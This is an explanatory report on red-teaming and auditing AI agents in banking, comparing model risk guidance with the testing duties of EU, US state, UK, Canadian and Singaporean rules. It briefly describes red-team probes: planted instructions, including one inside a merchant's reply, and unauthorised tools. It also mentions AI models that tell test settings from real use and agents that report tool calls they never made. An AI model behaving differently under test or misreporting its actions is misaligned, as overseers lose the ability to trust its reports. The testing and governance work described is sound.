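# Who must red-team AI agents: model risk management, independent audit and the duty to test

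## Model risk management, audit and red-teaming explained

Model risk management is the practice of listing, checking, monitoring and governing the quantitative models a company relies on, so that errors in them do not cause losses or harm. It developed in banking. Companies also use independent audits, in which someone not involved in the work checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses before others do. All these practices are older than today's AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Companies that deploy agents now have to work out how far the older checks apply to them and who is responsible for the testing.

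### The 2011 guidance

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to work out how much capital to hold. In 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published guidance on the risks of using models. It dealt mostly with validation, the critical review of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) traces today's practice to what supervisors issued after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, principally the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number. SR 11-7 went beyond validation to cover the whole life of a model, including how a bank builds, uses and governs it. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with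 a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope.

In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Expert opinion could serve as an input as long as the output was a number. They defined model risk as the chance that a bank comes to harm because it based a decision on "incorrect or misused" results from a model. Misuse matters because a bank can lose just as much by applying a sound formula to a market its designers never considered as by using a faulty formula.

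### The cycle, followed through a credit score

A bank might use a statistical formula to score applicants for personal loans. The formula uses an applicant's income, existing debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that they will default within twelve months. A loan officer sees the result as a score.

The bank starts by entering the model in an inventory. The entry records the model's purpose, the products it serves, its inputs and where they come from, its outputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to stay valid. A variant that needs its own validation, such as one for car loans, gets its own entry. One named party keeps the inventory for the whole bank, because two models that use the same data can fail together.

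The next factor is materiality, meaning how much depends on the model. A score that guides most of a bank's consumer lending should get a much more thorough review than one that picks which customers receive a leaflet.

Validators then examine conceptual soundness. They should not have built the model, use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. They read the developers' documentation and question the choices in it, such as whether the past borrowers in the data resemble the people now applying and whether another method would have done better. They also run sensitivity tests to find where the model stops being reliable. They change an applicant's income slightly and check whether the score jumps, then try several changes at once and some extreme values.

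Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank should expect about 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or roughly 20, and the count would fall between 360 and 440 about 95% of the time. If 620 borrowers defaulted, the validators would look for a cause. Independence is doubtful, though, because many people lose their jobs at the same time in a recession. A realistic interval would be wider, and the validators would have to defend the one they chose. The model might also rank applicants correctly while understating the risk of all of them, so ranking and absolute accuracy need different tests.

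This kind of comparison, on a period not used to build the model, is called back-testing. A twelve-month forecast takes twelve months to check, so the Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted early-warning measures that start soon after launch. For a loan book, one such measure would be missed first payments.

Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data feeds still work and that nobody has changed the code without recording it, and they compare the score with benchmarks such as credit bureau data. They also study overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores the score. If officers override it often, or if their overrides regularly turn out better than the score, the model probably needs rebuilding. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year and new validation after any material change.

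The cycle depends on effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The agencies broke it down into incentives, competence and influence. Influence is the easiest of these to fake on an organisation chart, and the agencies proposed a practical test for it, which is whether the bank has a track record of changing models because of validation. Even good validation reports do not provide effective challenge if they never lead to changes.

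Banks that buy a model from a vendor must still meet these requirements. They must validate their own use of the model, and if the vendor keeps the code secret, they rely more on sensitivity tests, benchmarks and their own outcomes. Most companies that deploy AI agents are in the same position because they rent the underlying model from the developer that built it.

### The three lines

The Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is the usual way to describe how a company divides responsibility for risk. The first line runs the business and manages the risks involved. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about the whole arrangement. In the credit-score example, the lending department owns the model, a validation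 team in the risk function challenges it, and internal audit checks whether the validation team is doing its job. The institute published a new version in July 2026, and Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

Two details of this arrangement bear on who should test an AI agent. Second-line staff are independent of the people who built the model, but they are still part of management. The IIA conceded in the earlier version of its model that they are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. Internal auditors, meanwhile, are not supposed to repeat the validation. Under the 2011 guidance, an auditor who had done some of the validation could not assess the framework as a whole. A bank could hire outsiders to validate, but someone inside still had to understand their results,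 track the problems they found and make sure the bank dealt with them.

### Validation, evaluation, red-teaming, audit and certification

People use the terms "model risk management", "audit" and "red-teaming" loosely, and "audit" in particular can mean anything from a week of adversarial testing to a review of paperwork. The three differ in who does the work, what they measure against and what they deliver.

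| Check | Who does it | Against what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Staff or contractors who neither built nor use the model | The model's stated purpose and design | Approval, limits on use or rejection, with an account of the model's weaknesses |
| Evaluation | Usually the developer or the deployer (the company that puts the AI to use), sometimes outside researchers | Rules for success on set tasks | Scores, such as the share of tasks passed |
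| Red-teaming | Testers playing the attacker, from inside or outside | A harm or breach that they try to bring about | Demonstrated failures and the steps that led to them |
| Audit | Internal audit or an outside body, independent of the work under review | Criteria known beforehand: a law, a standard, the company's own claims | A reported conclusion |
| Certification | An outside certification body | A published standard | A certificate with a scope and usually an expiry date |

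One check can form part of another. Validators may run evaluations and commission a red team, and an auditor may then check whether the company fixed what the red team found. The checks also fail in different ways. If a red team finds nothing, that shows only that those testers did not find a way in during the time they had. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) adds that red-teaming is often episodic, with testers examining one version intensively and nobody testing the next as hard.

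Auditing of AI companies is still developing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing for the most capable systems as a rigorous check by outsiders, who verify what developers claim about safety and security and assess whether the developers' systems and conduct meet the standards that apply. The paper proposes that auditors have deep access to non-public information and give each conclusion an assurance level, which shows how much confidence it deserves.

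### Agents and trajectories

An AI agent consists of at least one generative AI model and the surrounding software, often called scaffolding, that gives the model tools and lets it act. This definition comes from the US standards institute NIST, whose *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that companies can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly but stresses that they plan, adapt as they go through a task whose outcome is uncertain, and may delegate parts of it to other agents. The scaffolding matters for testing because two companies can rent the same model, give it different tools and permissions, and end up with agents that need quite different tests.

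A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, with its inputs, tool calls, messages and actions. Testers need it because the final answer can mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. A tester has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists. The end result can also look fine when the agent has skipped a mandatory check, called its tools in the wrong order, or reported using a tool that it never called.

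Testers can disagree about what counts as failure even when they have the whole record. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking test in which their model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed under the test's rules, but the engineers thought it had found a better solution for the user. An airline's compliance officer might well consider it a failure.

A red team for a language model tries to draw out harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the target for an agent as a harmful action, which testers may reach through a sequence of inputs spread over several turns, tools and sessions. An agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool call would pass a test that looks only for harmful text. Testers therefore also probe for tools the agent was not supposed to have, feed malformed values into its tool calls,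 and plant an instruction early in a task to see whether it triggers an action later. Planting an instruction tests long-horizon behaviour, which is what an agent does over a task of many steps, lasting hours or days, in which early actions shape later ones.

### The assumptions that agents strain

The credit score had a fixed set of inputs and one output. An agent takes a series of actions based on web pages, retrieved documents and messages from other agents, which nobody can list in advance. Those actions can differ between two runs of the same task, so a validator who samples some runs learns less about the rest. An agent that usually succeeds can also be unreliable over repeated attempts. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

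Periodic validation also depends on the model staying the same between validations. Aldridge and Krawciw describe this as the assumption that consistent inputs will produce consistent outputs from one validation to the next, and argue that continuous retraining breaks it. Many agents do not retrain themselves but still change. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that the provider can update the underlying model on its own schedule, so an agent the bank validated yesterday may run on different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) today, with no change recorded at the bank. Vendor models posed a milder form of this problem in 2011, but the pace is now faster. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

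Model risk management also depends on knowing what a model is used for. If someone applies a personal-loan score to small businesses, a reviewer can see the misuse by comparing the model's inventory entry with what the department is doing. But an agent's purpose comes from instructions in ordinary language, and an employee who edits them can change that purpose without changing the model or triggering a review.

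The most consequential assumption is that harm arrives through a human decision. The 2011 definition of model risk refers to decisions based on outputs, which suggests a person who reads the number and could reconsider. Automated lending had already weakened this assumption, since a computer can approve a loan without an officer. But that computer chooses from a short list (approve, decline, refer), and the bank can cap the size of each loan. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe agents that write to databases, execute trades and send messages to customers, so the loss or data breach can come before any human review. They argue from how agents work and use a simulated inventory of 17 agents as an illustration, not a record of failures at real banks, but their description of what agents can do is hard to dispute.

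A credit-scoring model also gives the same score whether or not a validator is watching. By contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Two questions and four views

Two questions remain. How could validation and audit, which were designed for systems that return an estimate or an answer, cover long-horizon behaviour? And who should commission the tests (order them, set their scope, pay for them and receive the findings), and who should answer for the results?

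People who work on the problem fall into roughly four camps. Some, including Narayanan and Nagaraj, would extend model risk management to agents, with an inventory that updates itself as the agents change. Others would test agents as an operational and security risk, much as companies already test their networks. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST that cybersecurity practice still applies to agents but needs adapting. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable systems. The fourth camp thinks existing duties are enough, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies have for now left the choice of controls for agents to each bank's own risk management.

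## What US bank supervisors expect for AI agents

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they jointly replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies also withdrew older documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the text, withdrew four, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk.

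### What changed for ordinary models

The agencies narrowed the definition of a model. The method must now be complex and rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, whereas the 2011 definition also allowed mathematical theory. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A program that follows fixed rules to release payments is therefore not a model, regardless of the amount it releases. The agencies also describe model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which fits a mispriced loan better than a leaked customer file.

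The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it depends on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The agencies no longer expect even large banks to review every model yearly. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use the model before validating it, provided the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

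The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure" of the bank's risk function. A bank therefore does not need a separate validation department, but the agencies still want effective challenge and warn about conflicts of interest between the teams that build models and the teams that validate them. A small, capable team that can reject a model would satisfy the text better than a large department that approves everything.

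Internal audit keeps roughly the role it had in 2011. It assesses the bank's model risk practices without redoing the validation. The agencies describe this role for "cases where internal audit is part of" those practices, so they do not assume that every bank uses its auditors this way.

Under the guidance, a bank should still validate a vendor's model, even though it may never see the code. If the bank has customised the model, it should document and justify the changes. These expectations would transfer quite naturally to a rented AI model if the guidance covered one.

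None of these provisions is enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A missing validation report is therefore not grounds for criticism unless the examiner can also point to such a violation or practice.

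### Footnote 3

The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are, in the agencies' words, "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies do not describe agents as low-risk or reject inventories, validation or effective challenge as ways to check them. Their reason for the exclusion could no longer apply once the technology changes less quickly.

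Under the footnote's third sentence, a bank should still use its own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for anything the document does not cover, whether an agent or a spreadsheet. The footnote therefore does not permit a bank to run agents without controls, but the bank has to choose them itself, without a list from the agencies. The OCC's bulletin repeats the exclusion in its summary but omits the third sentence, so a banker who read only the bulletin could wrongly conclude that agents need no controls.

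The agencies confirm that the principles in SR 26-2 apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. They don't define "generative" or "agentic", and many real systems combine parts that are covered with parts that aren't. Suppose a lending agent collects an applicant's documents, extracts the income figure, calls the bank's credit-scoring model and drafts the offer letter. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The agencies count input quality among the sources of model risk, so a careful validator would want to know how the agent got the income figure, but would examine the agent only as a source of data. Nothing in SR 26-2 would lead anyone to test whether prompts could make the agent change the letter.

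### The OCC's framework for examiners

Less than seven months later, on 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, which guides its examiners on the systems that footnote 3 had set aside. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law and nearly everyone else call artificial intelligence, so the term here does not mean a machine smarter than people. The OCC notes that its April guidance already covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework therefore applies more to generative and agentic AI. It also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

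The framework guides examiners and creates no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks also do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much risk the board will accept), because the OCC wants examiners to treat AI as adding to existing risks such as credit, compliance and operational risk. Banks still have good reason to read the framework, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, recommends as a view of what examiners may consider.

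The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management extensions; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
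| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

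For example, a bank might deploy an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the transaction, writes to the merchant and can refund the customer. Under the first pillar, the bank may record what the agent is and is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Unlike an inventory entry for a credit score, this record lists permissions as well as a purpose. A tester could test each boundary in the record, for example by trying to make the agent refund a payment outside its limit or open the records of a customer who has not complained.

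The bank then grades the use. The OCC suggests grading by the potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, and it explicitly excludes technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The April definition of a model would probably not have covered such a rules-based agent. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, how broad the agent's permissions are and what other systems depend on it. In April the agencies had judged a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. The value of a single refund is a poor guide to the dispute agent's risk. A bank would also want to know how many refunds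 the agent can issue before someone notices a mistake, and whether it can get the money back.

The framework ends by defining risk tiers and giving a method for sorting uses into them. The OCC labels both the definitions and the method as illustrative, so a bank can keep its own scale. The principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences grow, with less autonomy, closer human oversight, more independent validation and stronger recovery arrangements. In the OCC's terms, a human "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" watches the system at work and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If the dispute agent closes a thousand cases an hour, one supervisor with a dashboard could hardly intervene in practice, despite having the authority, and an examiner could reasonably ask about that.

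### Model risk management, testing and audit in the framework

In April the agencies excluded AI agents from model risk management. One of them has now partly reversed this, in the component on model risk management extensions, by telling its examiners that they may draw on model risk principles. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles "may be instructive" for how a bank develops, uses, validates, governs and monitors AI. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, its reliance on outside or continuously updating models, and the variation in its outputs for the same input. The two positions are compatible because neither binds a bank, but they leave a bank's validation team unsure whether validating agents is part of its job.

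The OCC ties the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing to how much depends on the use. Because independence is included, an examiner may ask who ran a test as well as what it found. On resilience, the OCC says that for more consequential or more autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent, keep the service going and put things right for customers. These drills check the bank's response more than the agent's behaviour, but they are useful for long tasks because an agent that has worked for six hours may have left half-finished changes in several systems, and switching it off does not reverse them.

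Monitoring in the framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and can include observing the agent in real time. A bank that tracked only the share of disputes its agent settled correctly would miss the one run in fifty thousand in which the agent sent a customer's file to the wrong merchant. Under cybersecurity, the OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the points through which an intruder can get in. Under resilience, it includes other people's agents that use the bank's ordinary channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to move money.

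The OCC places internal audit and independent challenge under a single component, assurance, although model risk management keeps the two jobs apart. This grouping does not decide which department should provide the challenge for an agent, and a bank with no validation team for agents might be tempted to let internal audit do both jobs. Nobody independent would then check the auditors' own tests. The OCC also places vendor risk under assurance, which makes sense for rented models because the company that built the model holds much of the evidence about how it behaves.

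Only the OCC issued this framework, which applies to its examinations of national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve or the FDIC shares the job of examining a state-chartered bank with a state agency, and the states have produced their own guide.

### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, in the trade newspaper *American Banker*. That is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the very largest banks mostly hold national charters. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as a first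 attempt to define AI oversight inside both banks and financial technology companies. Many financial technology companies have no federal bank supervisor.

By November this had begun to affect ordinary examinations. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that state regulators were making banks' use of AI part of routine supervision and telling banks how they expected them to document it. The states therefore seem to expect somewhat more documentation than the OCC does, although both sort uses by risk. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) suggests that the basic question of where a bank uses AI may be the hardest to answer. This is difficult with agents because employees can assemble them from software the bank already licenses, and an agent may arrive as a new feature in a product the bank approved years ago.

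### What examiners were asking in 2026

Federal examiners had started asking banks about AI before either guide existed. In June, Tolomia (2026) relayed in Quartz a Reuters report in which three people with knowledge of the matter said the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, in writing and in person. They said examiners press banks on higher-risk uses, such as lending, verifying customers' identities and screening payments against sanctions lists. The agencies had not required particular practices and were mostly gathering facts. Three unnamed sources are weak evidence for a claim about every examination, but the OCC's decision to publish a framework in November is consistent with their account.

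The *American Banker* opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that the fact-finding will lead examiners to ask each bank, on grounds of safety and soundness, for its own framework for monitoring and testing generative and agentic AI and for its form of effective challenge. The piece notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though the agencies had called it guidance. That law covers which agency documents must go to Congress, so the finding does not make SR 26-2 binding, but it does support the piece's practical point that banks can feel bound by a text whatever its label. The prediction about examiners' questions has held up fairly well, since the November framework includes both testing and independent challenge.

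The OCC and the FDIC have adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that these shift attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. An examiner who learns that nobody has tested the dispute agent would probably need to connect the gap to a serious possible loss before formally criticizing the bank. It is hard to see how an examiner could do that for an agent that only drafts internal memos.

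### The request for information

In April the agencies announced that they would issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from banks, vendors and the public before deciding on a policy, and this one would be the obvious opportunity to settle what validating an agent involves. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

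A separate proposal for new guidance on banks' dealings with outside suppliers has moved faster. The three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration invited comments on it in a notice dated 11 September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). On 13 November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The guidance is not yet final, but its final wording could affect what banks can ask of AI developers, because most banks rent the models inside their agents.

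### Requirements, questions and red-teaming

The only binding requirement in these documents is that a US bank must operate safely and soundly and obey the laws that apply to each activity, whether a clerk, a formula or an agent does the work. Under footnote 3, the bank's own risk practices should guide its controls over agents, but the footnote is part of guidance that the agencies describe as unenforceable. Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to run a particular test on an agent, run it at a set interval or assign it to a named department. Using an untested agent is therefore not a violation in itself, but it can become one if the agent breaks a law or has such wide powers that running it untested is an unsafe practice.

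A bank should also be ready for examiners to ask where it uses AI, what each agent is allowed to do, who is responsible for it and how the bank graded the risk. They may also ask which tests the bank ran, how independent the testers were, what it knows about the vendor's model, and how it would stop an agent and repair the damage. If the bank decided not to test something, it will need a reason consistent with the risk grade it gave.

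SR 26-2 never mentions red-teaming or adversarial testing. The tests it does mention, which suit a forecasting model, are checks on data from outside the sample or from another period, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and reviews of data quality. The OCC's framework has a separate component for testing, and its executive summary refers to more independent validation for high-consequence uses, but neither that summary nor the sixteen component titles mention red-teaming. Even if the illustrative detail mentions it, that would not create a duty, because the OCC says throughout that the framework sets no expectations for banks. The state playbook creates no duty either, since Pape describes it as material that examiners "may use". A bank that red-teams its agents today does so because of its own risk assessment, a contract or some other law.

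## Testing duties in other laws and supervisory rules

US bank supervisors leave each bank to decide how to test its agents. Lawmakers and supervisors elsewhere have been more specific, and the European Union has written red-teaming into law. That rule applies to the developers of the largest models, but a bank that rents such a model and builds an agent on it has different duties, most of them more general.

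### EU rules for the largest models

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission says this affects a small number of companies. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

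The Act doesn't require an outside tester, so a developer could satisfy the article with its own red team. *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market.

The stricter expectation comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip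 the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable search (the Code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days). As long as qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could cover many releases.

A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act. *Article 55* then requires it to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code may shape expectations of developers well beyond Europe.

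The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Code covers them through its rules on models. Evaluators should test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, and the risks they must consider include loss of control over the model. The Code also covers repeat testing in more detail than most of the other texts. If adding tools, further training or more computing power per task undermines the earlier safety case, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed.

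Developers commission and pay for all of this testing themselves. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Of the regimes compared here, this one most clearly gives a public body the power to order the test and receive the findings directly.

### California and New York

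California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties for that work. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

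The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't mention adversarial testing. A developer whose framework promises outside red-teaming before every major release breaks the law if it skips the test. If the framework instead says the company relies mainly on its own staff, the developer probably complies without hiring outside testers. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, although customers and reporters can read the frameworks and compare them.

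SB 53 covers agents only in extreme cases. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A bank's agent that refunds the wrong customers falls far below that threshold. The listed routes to catastrophic harm include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also say how they manage such risks when they use models internally, which matters because they now use agents for much of their own work.

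New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53, for instance by requiring developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It also sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an outside audit, although some US lawmakers have proposed rules for evaluators.

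### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has a second set of testing duties, which depend on what a system is for rather than the size of the model. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A lending agent that judges whether applicants can repay would probably count as high-risk, but the dispute agent, which handles contested card payments, probably would not.

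The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider must also make the system suitably robust against attacks, expressly including inputs designed to cause a mistake. The Act does not require a red team to try such inputs, though it is hard to see how a provider could show robustness without trying some. For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside assessor. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment.

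None of this applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also give the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

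Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, but they don't have to test it. However, a bank that builds its own lending agent on a rented model and uses it under its own name is the provider of that agent and must test it, even though another company trained the model.

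The bank doesn't become the provider of the underlying model by connecting it to a payment system and a customer database, because this uses practically no computing. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change uses a large amount of computing, roughly a third of the amount used to train the original.

### Bank supervisors in the UK and Canada

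British and Canadian supervisors approach AI through model risk management, and neither has copied the US exclusion of generative and agentic AI. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out its approach in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method but allows its output to be qualitative. A language model that applies statistical techniques to produce text or an action fits that definition fairly well. It would not have fitted the 2011 US definition, which required a numerical output.

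The PRA expects independent validation, which a bank's own staff can provide if they are separate from the model's developers. Banks should revalidate models regularly, the most important ones more often, and review them after material changes. SS1/23 does not name adversarial testing. The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework, while the US agencies let each bank decide who is responsible. When a bank buys a model, it should satisfy itself that the vendor validated the model to the bank's own internal standard. This is hard to meet for a rented language model, because the developer may share little more than a published report.

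Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies more widely than the British statement, covering federally regulated insurers and trust companies as well as banks, whether or not they use models to calculate capital. OSFI expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, and asks institutions to consider a model's autonomy when they rate its risk. People independent of the model's developers should review it before use, on a schedule that reflects its risk rating, and after significant changes. As in the UK, nothing in the guideline singles out red-teaming.

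Both texts would give a validation team clear grounds to examine the dispute agent. The team would still have to decide whether to compare the agent's refunds with those of experienced staff or to send the agent a merchant's reply containing a planted instruction. A team trained on credit models may well think only of the comparison.

### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, expressly to AI agents. The main expectations, as listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that institutions should assign clear accountability, manage AI risks throughout a system's life, manage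 the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. A bank remains accountable for AI that others develop or operate in the services it delivers, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

MAS's guidelines on board oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the controls on how a bank builds, checks and runs each system apply from October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), a law firm's summary of the earlier draft, places testing among the later controls. A bank that launches an agent today has almost two years before MAS expects the full set. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would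 be useful, which suggests that it doesn't regard the general guidelines as enough.

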